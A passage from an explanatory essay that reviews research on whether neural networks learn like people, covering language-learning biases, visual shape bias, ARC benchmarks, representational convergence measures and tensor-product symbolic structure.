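They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time, on 124 versions of a newspaper corpus. Local uncertainty, measured with three tokens of context, accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in how well either design predicted the text. Local uncertainty was 2.92 for ordinary English and 4.60 for the fixed shuffle, but only 2.98 for reversed English, because reversal keeps neighbours next to each other. Artificial languages generated by random machines showed the same trend.

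This explains much of the earlier disagreement. A learner that relies on nearby clues should find reversal easy and scrambling hard, which is roughly the pattern both camps report. People probably share this preference for nearby clues, since they also take in language bit by bit with limited memory. But the preference is very general and does not provide the specific rules about phrases that Chomsky had in mind. Someya and colleagues also stress that their evidence is correlational.

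### How much text a child needs

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, well over 100,000 times as much.

Giving models less text does not make them learn like children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared models trained on child-sized amounts of text and found that they generally do worse than people on grammar tests. Many of these models also had advantages that a child lacks. One competition winner, for example, went through its 100 million words ten times. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard made acceptable progress on grammar as the data grew, but they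 improved more slowly on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

Bowers and Mitchell see the gap as a sign that networks lack people's innate biases. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) offers another possible explanation, that children get better at learning. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every month of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by a tenth between 20 and 22 months. Across 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so the odds roughly triple in those two months. For GPT-2 models trained on speech from children's homes, the equivalent figure was about 1.

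Frank mentions several possible causes, including maturing memory and the use of known words to work out new ones. The data, which are parents' reports of what their children say, cannot separate these causes. Still, if he is right, part of a child's advantage develops during learning and need not be there at the start.

With enough text, soft biases should matter less. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that the fixed shuffle raised perplexity by 58 per cent for GPT-2 but by only 17 per cent for the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 14 billion weights. They conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the larger models had completed their ordinary training before they saw any impossible language, so this is not a test of a starting prior. Size also seems to explain less than these figures suggest. Within the Qwen2.5 family, where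 every model had read the same amount of text, the increase stayed at about 22 per cent from half a billion weights to 7 billion, and fell only at 14 billion.

### Shape and texture

In vision, experimenters can show people and networks the same pictures. They can also draw on a well-known bias in children. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported in 1988 that two- and three-year-olds who learn a new name for an object extend it to things of the same shape, even if the size or material differs.

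Early results suggested that networks do the same. In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind found that networks trained on photographs matched objects by shape more than by colour. The strength of this preference varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, even though these networks labelled photographs about equally well.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, using images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, and a standard network, ResNet-50, about 22 per cent. The team then retrained the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and the network's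 figure rose to about 81 per cent. The design therefore did not force the bias towards texture, which came largely from the training data.

Later networks scored closer to people on this test. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 87 per cent in 2023 for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the test. They removed one kind of cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measured the loss of accuracy. On this measure, even the older networks depended mostly on local shape (the outlines of small parts), not texture. The usual summary, that networks rely on texture and people on shape, is therefore out of date. But if a network reaches a human-like score only after training on billions of images, we can't conclude that it started with a child's bias.

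A network that agrees with people on ordinary pictures can still be fooled by a deliberate attack, in which a barely visible change makes it confidently label an apple as a toaster. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a remedy in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). They gave a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with added noise and small shifts, and combined predictions from several of its layers. Attacks on this network produced changes that made sense to people. For example, an attack meant to turn a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud look like snow.

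Jie Zhang and colleagues showed later that year that the network was much less robust than it had seemed. Attackers usually find a damaging change by following the slope of the network's output, and the added randomness had hidden that slope. Stronger attacks removed most of the protection. Training on several resolutions may bring a network's categories closer to people's, but small changes can still fool the network without fooling people. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts hidden differences of this kind.

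### Objects, numbers, places and goals

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies start with a few systems of core knowledge. One covers objects, which hold together, move along continuous paths and affect each other only by contact. Others cover number, space, and agents that act towards goals. Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two dolls go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one, as if they had expected two.

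François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a series of tests on this idea. In a 2019 paper he argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A fair test should therefore require only knowledge that everyone has, and measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In his ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules involve, for example, counting objects, completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it hits something.

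Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on the second version of ARC-AGI. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The third version replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. At its launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Mowshowitz reports that by November, Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

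We can infer little about priors from these scores. In the counting-rule example, a learner that began at 1,000 to 1 against the rule and one that began at even odds would both be nearly certain of it after thirty sentences. Someone who tested them only then could not tell them apart. Modern models have seen trillions of tokens, and their developers can also train them on ARC-style puzzles, so a model may have learned from training what a baby has at five months. Also, the gain from 70.3 to 100 per cent in the adapted set-up came from the software around the model, not from the model's concepts.

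Matching behaviour also does not show that networks and people use the same mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald discuss an example from the linguist Philip Resnik: sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation.

Even when models score highly, their mistakes can show how they differ from people. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Repetition alone accounts for some of that drop, because a model with an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each try gets five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time.

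Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than it did with text. These models can solve puzzles about abstract objects and still misjudge what is in a picture that a person reads at a glance. Because the questions grew out of known failures, they are good for finding such differences but cannot show how common the differences are in ordinary use.

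## Do separately trained networks form the same representations?

Networks that give the same answers may still work differently inside. Researchers check by feeding the same inputs to two networks and comparing their representations. Most of the recent work of this kind responds to a hypothesis from 2024.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are two shadows of the same animal. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should therefore represent dogs more similarly as they improve, much as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

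### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why separately trained networks might form similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, while one that must also name animals and judge distances has far fewer options. Second, if a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to get close to it, whereas small ones fall short in different ways. Third, the bias towards simple functions should steer large networks away from needlessly complicated solutions. The second argument assumes a single best representation. If several are equally good, large networks could settle on different ones.

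They also proved convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Its error is lowest when the similarity between their representations equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance predicts. If snow and sledges occur together eight times as often, the value is log 8 for both pictures and words. But the proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to photograph.

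The original evidence came from two comparisons. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more standard tasks had representations more similar to each other. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. The highest similarity score in the second comparison was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

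### Two measures of similarity

The fifth neuron in one network has no special relation to the fifth neuron in another, and the networks may differ in size. Researchers therefore give the networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each one represents as similar. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

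The measure behind the 0.16 counts shared nearest neighbours. For each input i, list the k inputs whose representations are closest to it in network A, do the same for network B, and see how much the two lists overlap:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are dog, lion and wolf in network A, and dog, lion and mouse in network B, the score for "cat" is 2/3. When one network processes captions and the other pictures, a picture and its caption count as the same input.

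Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how similar the inputs are. For each network, subtract the average representation, then make a table of the similarity between every two inputs. If K_ij and L_ij are the entries for inputs i and j in the two tables,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

The result is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and decreases as they match less closely. CKA uses every pair of inputs, including distant ones, so researchers call it a global measure, while neighbour overlap is a local one.

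### What unrelated networks score

In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the computer scientist Maria Brbić recalls starting by asking why a measure should show any similarity between two random models that have never seen any data.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the chance score for neighbour overlap as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours listed for each input and n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,001, each input has 1,000 possible neighbours. Each of the 10 on network A's list has a 10 in 1,000 chance of also being on network B's list, so the lists share 0.1 inputs on average. Dividing by 10 gives a chance score of 0.01, which doesn't depend on the size of the networks.

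CKA's chance score depends on a network's width, which is the number of values (dimensions) in each representation. In a very wide network, random representations are nearly at right angles to one another, so each input resembles almost nothing but itself. Both similarity tables then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which CKA counts as agreement. For n inputs and pure noise spread evenly over d dimensions, the score is about d/(d + n − 1). With 1,001 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000. Real representations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers these scores, but wider networks still score higher by chance.

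Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above their average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture, which destroys any real correspondence. They repeated the whole procedure for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They then set the new zero at the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the scores so that a perfect match still scores 1. If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

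They applied this to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using the same Wikipedia pictures. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The correction removes most of the evidence for global convergence but doesn't disprove it, since a correlation of 0.45 remains.

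### Links and distances

The two measures differ in scale and in whether they use exact distances. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how close they are. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* To get a large-scale measure that ignores exact distances, they joined all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. A tree over 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

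After the shuffling correction, this score still rose with model size, and it tracked neighbour overlap closely across the 204 pairs (a rank correlation of 0.968). You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. At one setting, where a 20 per cent difference in length reduces the credit to about 16 per cent, the scores fell to 39 per cent of their original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. Bigger models stood out less as the length requirement became stricter.

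You et al. conclude that models converge on links at both scales, and much less on distances. But the minimum spanning tree may be a weak test of large-scale structure, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

### Broad categories and fine detail

The ten nearest neighbours of a car in a set of 1,024 pictures may just be the few other vehicles. With millions of pictures, a vision model can pick out cars in the same pose, while a language model picks out captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the set to 15 million, and the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

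The picture–caption score stayed stable as the set grew when the neighbourhood always covered the closest 1 per cent. A score of 0.008 is far above chance for a set that large, but fewer than one in a hundred of the closest neighbours match. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing description can't fully explain the difference.

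They also found that recent language models were no longer becoming more similar to vision models as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that this depends on the captions. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its similarity to a vision model was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, both before and after the shuffling correction. Similarity did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

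Even with good captions, Herbst and colleagues found similarity scores only a little above 0.3 between a vision model and a language model, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. About 100 of the thousands of dimensions in each language model were enough to capture most of the similarity on the Wikipedia pictures. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result concerns broad categories and does not answer the objection about fine detail.

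A single caption is also only one of many possible descriptions of a scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) used several captions of the same scene to separate what they have in common from accidents of wording. The method treats the measured CKA as the underlying similarity multiplied by the reliability of the captions and the reliability of the pictures. If the underlying similarity is 0.6, single captions have a reliability of 0.7 and the pictures are perfectly reliable, the measured CKA will be 0.42. Correcting for reliability can change which model scores higher. On single captions, a text model with 22 million weights scored above every language model with 7 billion. After the correction, it scored below the Pythia family of language models on one of the two datasets, a collection of video clips.

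### Before and after the decision

Similarity may also depend on which layers are compared. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the activity alone, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, the average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

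The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Untrained models, with random weights, were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Taken at face value, this means that training makes models less alike, whereas the Platonic hypothesis predicts that it makes them more alike.

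Usama and Chang did not correct for width, so the same problem applies to these figures. Language models of this size typically have a few thousand dimensions, several times the number of problems. With 3,000 dimensions and 800 problems, pure noise would score about 0.79, so the 0.864 for untrained models may be mostly chance. But width is probably not the whole explanation, because neighbour overlap, which width hardly affects, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Perhaps random networks mainly preserve which problems share the same words, and training replaces this with something more specific to each model.

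Width is less likely to explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, because a transformer's residual stream is equally wide at every layer. However, Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Someone should repeat the measurement with the shuffling correction before anyone relies on the drop.

### Matching neurons and features

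Even a CKA of 1 would not show that two networks contain the same features. Suppose network A has one neuron for fur and one for wheels. In network B, one neuron outputs the sum of A's two values, and the other outputs their difference plus a constant to keep it positive. The distances between inputs are the same in both networks, apart from a constant factor, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet neither neuron in B represents fur alone or wheels alone. Universality, as Olah and colleagues defined it, therefore needs a more direct test.

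One test is to look for neurons in different networks that respond to the same inputs. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found such neurons in vision models with different designs, tasks and training, and called them Rosetta Neurons. Huh and colleagues describe them as a common dictionary that all the models discovered independently. The evidence from language models is weaker. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently had a counterpart in the other models. The neurons with counterparts usually had a clear meaning.

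The shared features may be directions instead of single neurons. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) says that such methods add to the Platonic hypothesis the assumption that the shared representation is sparse, so any one scene involves only a few of the many possible concepts. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues matched dictionary features across different language models by correlating their activity, and found that the matched features were related to one another in similar ways in each model.

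A failure to find a match is hard to interpret, because the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns depends partly on its random start. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same model from different random starts. In one case with large dictionaries, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. A feature that seems to be missing from a second model may therefore be present in the model but absent from its dictionary.

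### Comparisons with brains

If the world itself shapes representations, brains should share them too. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) mainly compares brains with one another. The team used fMRI scans, which track blood flow, from eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. For each person separately, a program learned a representation that stays nearly the same when the person sees a picture again. The team then searched for a rotation to align one person's representation with another's, using only pictures that the other person had not seen. With no shared pictures to match, the search had to rely on the pattern of clusters in each representation.

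They tested the rotations on 515 pictures that everyone had seen. When they translated one person's response to a picture into another person's representation, the correct picture ranked 2.7th on average, compared with 258th by chance. Methods that learned from matching pairs did only somewhat better, with an average rank of about 1.7. Human visual representations therefore share enough geometry for a program to align them without matching pairs.

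These people share a species and much of their experience, so their similarity is little evidence about networks. In a more relevant side comparison, the team translated each person's brain activity into the representations of existing networks. The average rank was between 5.5 and 7 with vision models and 7.9 with a language model, so a simple formula can turn activity in the brain's visual areas into something close to a text model's representation. But the team had to fit the formula to the data, and such a fit can succeed even when the two systems organise much of their information differently.

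### Data that people chose

Networks trained on human photographs and writing may agree simply because people selected the data, an objection that also applies to natural abstractions. Ordinary cameras add to this bias because they record only the light that human eyes can see. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in how systems are designed, since developers often try to build systems that resemble people, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware.

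Landau and Keren (2026) add a philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A horse in poor light might produce the same activity in a network as a dog does. That activity could stand for dogs, in which case the network has made an error, or for anything that is either a dog or a dimly lit horse. Similarity scores can't distinguish these possibilities, and two networks that confuse the same animals will look perfectly alike. Landau and Keren argue that researchers have to find out how the rest of the network uses the activity, as work on circuits tries to do.

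The best reply to the worry about human data comes from models trained on molecules, materials and proteins rather than everyday photographs and conversation. MIT researchers compared 59 of these scientific models and found that they converge on similar representations, according to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture*. Some of the models take in molecules as strings of code, and others use the positions of atoms in space. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven leading models of the forces between atoms. Despite their different designs and data, the seven models organise atomic environments in similar ways, and the researchers could map them all into one shared space that preserved trends across the periodic table.

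Habits of photography and conversation can't explain these similarities, but human choices still shape the data. Scientists chose which molecules to study, and models of atomic forces usually learn from simulations that rely on a few standard approximations to quantum mechanics. Models trained on the same approximation may share its errors. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained on simulations that use different approximations. Only the similarity that comes from the atoms themselves should remain.

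## Can a network's representations be rewritten as symbols and rules?

Similarity scores can show that two networks group the same inputs together, but not how either network represents who did what to whom. If a network's representations can be rewritten as symbols and rules, its activity must contain both the parts of a sentence and each part's place in it, and later layers must use this information.

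### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and thought that the neural networks of their time could not explain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, contrasted speakers of a language with someone who has memorised a phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. (Vocabulary is different, since people can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".)

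Their explanation was that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. Mental representations must therefore have parts and a structure, as sentences do, and mental processes must respond to that structure. In the networks they criticised, a link between two units meant only that one unit affects the other.

A network could instead have one feature for "John as subject" and another for "Mary as object", but Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that such features can't always capture who does what to whom. If a network represents that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active features are John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, "loves" and "hates". The same features would be active if it represented that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as "the one who loves Mary", would distinguish the two cases, but the network would then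 need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

They accepted that someone could build a network that runs a symbolic program. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of thought, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to that language. The second outcome would disappoint someone who hoped networks would replace symbols, but it would help someone trying to understand a trained network, because there would be symbols inside to find.

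### Binding a word to its role

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a way for patterns of activity to have structure. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treated a structure as a set of fillers, each bound to a role. In a simple sentence, the fillers are the words and the roles are grammatical positions such as subject and object.

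Let dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Adding vectors for the roles, subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), doesn't distinguish the two sentences, because both sums contain the same four vectors and equal (2, 2).

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies instead. Every number in the filler is multiplied by every number in the role, which gives a grid:

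(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ × rⱼ.

So dog ⊗ subject is a grid with 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. A sentence is the sum of its bound pairs. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become two different grids:

| | Dog bites man: subject | Dog bites man: object | Man bites dog: subject | Man bites dog: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find the subject, multiply each row of the grid by the subject vector, number by number, and add up the products. For "dog bites man", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for dog. For "man bites dog", the result is (0, 1), the vector for man.

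The readout is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the object role were (0.6, 0.8) instead, reading "dog bites man" with the subject vector would give (1, 0.6), or dog plus 0.6 of man. Reading it with (1, −0.75) would give (1, 0) again, because that vector's product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The number of roles that can be read out exactly therefore can't exceed the number of values in a role vector.

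Smolensky thought that the information in a network often has "useful symbolic descriptions", while the processing consists of many soft constraints acting at once. He did not want networks to apply symbolic rules one after another, and wrote that a network that merely implemented a symbolic system would be just as brittle as that system. Finding tensor products in a network is therefore evidence about its symbols, but only weak evidence about whether it follows rules.

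### Looking for bindings in trained networks

Smolensky showed how someone could design a network that binds words to roles. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced a way to check whether networks learn to do this by themselves. A researcher first decides what the fillers and roles are. A program then learns a vector for each of them, along with a final step that stretches, rotates and shifts the grid to match the network's activity h:

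h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

In a stricter test, researchers replace the network's activity with values computed from the formula and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this on networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of each network turns the list into a single vector, and the other half writes out the reversed list. When a letter's role was defined as its position counted from both ends, substitution gave the right output for at least 99.98 per cent of lists in each of the ten copies of one design.

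Defining a letter's role by counting only from the left gave a poor fit. So did ignoring order, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Defining the role by the letter's neighbours also did worse than counting from both ends, even though it provides 729 roles instead of 21. These failures are important because we would learn nothing from a formula that could fit any network.

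Zhang and McCoy (2026) extended the method in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. In small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, substitution worked 99.97 per cent of the time. They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", drawing the subject and object from 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five. They chose the roles (subject, verb and object) by hand, and every sentence followed the same template.

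For sentences, the measure was R², the share of the variation between sentences that the formula accounts for. R² was 0.90 or higher for three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for uses such as search. It was 0.64 to 0.74 for three language models, measured at the full stop.

The fixed template makes these figures harder to interpret. Each word vector had 128 or 256 values, and there were only 82 words. With that much room, the final step W can give every word–role pair its own vector, so that "actor as subject" has nothing in common with "actor as object". A high R² therefore shows that the contributions of the three words add up, but not that a word has the same code in different roles, which systematicity requires.

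Zhang and McCoy have a better test of sharing. They fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as "professor" as a subject, and then tested it on sentences that contained them. For the embedding models, the average R² was 0.95 on these sentences and 0.97 on familiar ones. In the number sequences, substitution still worked 94 per cent of the time on average, though it fell to 82 per cent in one copying network. McCoy and colleagues found a similar result with "scientist" as a subject. So a word's code in one role helps to predict its code in another. But the networks' training had included all these pairs, so the result shows that their code is regular without showing that they could handle a word in a new role.

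### What the formula leaves out

In the three language models, the formula does not account for between 26 and 36 per cent of the variation. Only three words change between sentences, so whatever a better fit could not recover must come from the words affecting one another's contributions. For example, "teach" might contribute something different after "professor" than after "spy". Zhang and McCoy suggest the fit is worse because language models, unlike embedding models, are not trained to summarise a sentence at the full stop.

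The variation that a formula fails to explain may not affect the network's output. In one network that reversed sequences, the formula accounted for only 83 per cent of the variation, yet substitution gave the right output every time. R² measures the size of a difference in activity, which need not match its effect on the output. Substitution is the more informative test for the language models. McCoy and colleagues tried it on one of them, GPT-OSS, in arithmetic, logic, code and language, and report that the model's behaviour remained largely the same.

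### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy also use the formula to explain why four common ways of studying networks work. One is arithmetic with representations. In their sequence networks, taking the vector for 2 1 7, subtracting the one for 3 1 0 and adding the one for 3 5 0 gives roughly the vector for 2 5 7. The last two sequences differ only in their second number, so everything cancels except

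W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂),

which replaces a 1 in second place with a 5. The closest match was the correct sequence 99.2 per cent of the time.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activity, such as the subject of a sentence. The formula provides a probe without further training. To find the subject, this probe undoes W as far as possible, reads out the filler of the subject role, and compares it with each word's vector. These ready-made probes mostly did about as well as trained ones and often failed in the same places. In one reversing network, a trained probe identified the first number correctly 58.7 per cent of the time, and the ready-made one did so 57.3 per cent of the time.

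A sparse autoencoder can be built in much the same way, with one feature for each word–role pair. Each feature measures how strongly its word is bound to its role. An ordinary autoencoder lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two separate features, but in the formula they share a word vector, and "actor as subject" and "chef as subject" share a role vector.

Activation patching, which Kallini and colleagues used on their counting models, copies activity from one run into another. For example, a model that reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should continue with "actor". If activity copied from the same text about a linguist makes it answer "linguist", that activity must contain the subject. Zhang and McCoy started from real activity and used the formula only to swap one subject for the other. Across layers and positions, the effects of this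 swap correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the real activity includes everything the formula fails to explain, so the formula only had to get the difference between two subjects right. The four methods also don't independently confirm binding. All of them would also work if each word–role pair simply had its own direction and these directions added up, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes.

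*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found shared structure in a network's representation of a game board. The vectors for two squares are more alike when the squares are close together on the same row, column or diagonal. This pattern is harder to explain if the representation is a list of unrelated features, which would not need to have it.

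### Attention heads that handle variables

A rule needs something that operates on the symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this in Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it puzzles like this one:

pen tree pen / cup road cup / fish lamp …

The answer is "fish", because the pattern is ABA. Other puzzles use the pattern ABB. Psychologists have used the same patterns to test whether seven-month-old babies can learn rules. The model got 95 per cent of the puzzles right, and it could not rely on having read the words together before, because they were random.

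Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the puzzle:

1. In the early layers, heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier copy of the same word and pass on its position. "First word of the example" then acts as the variable A.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the puzzle attend to these variables in the two complete examples and predict that A comes next.
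3. In the late layers, heads find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, and the model outputs "fish".

The main test of this account uses a second puzzle with the first two words of each example exchanged:

tree pen pen / road cup cup / lamp fish …

The answer is again "fish", but this time because the pattern is ABB and "fish" is the second word. Yang and colleagues copied the output of the early or middle heads from this puzzle into the first one. If the heads carry variables, the model should then choose the second word of the first puzzle, which is "lamp". The model did shift towards "lamp". Neither puzzle has "lamp" as its answer, so the copied output cannot simply have contained the answer.

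They also switched off the heads in each group, starting with those that had the largest effect in the copying test. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the least important heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all of them were off. This is strong evidence that the model relies on these heads for this task, although each of the two tests used only 20 puzzles.

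The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads depend mostly on the variable but also contain traces of the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model carries out an approximate version of their scheme, and suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task is also unusually easy for this kind of mechanism, because a position within three words is enough to define a variable, whereas in algebra x can appear anywhere.

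### Turning networks into code

If a network follows rules, it should be possible to write them down as a program that does the same job. One approach is to design the network so that it's easy to convert. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) describes a modified transformer that a computer can convert into readable Python after training. These transformers performed reasonably well compared with standard ones of similar size, but they were harder to train because they have to choose between separate options rather than make small adjustments. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts programs from a purpose-built design, the Discrete Transformer. Such work shows that gradient descent can find readable programs when the design allows little else, but not that ordinary networks contain them.

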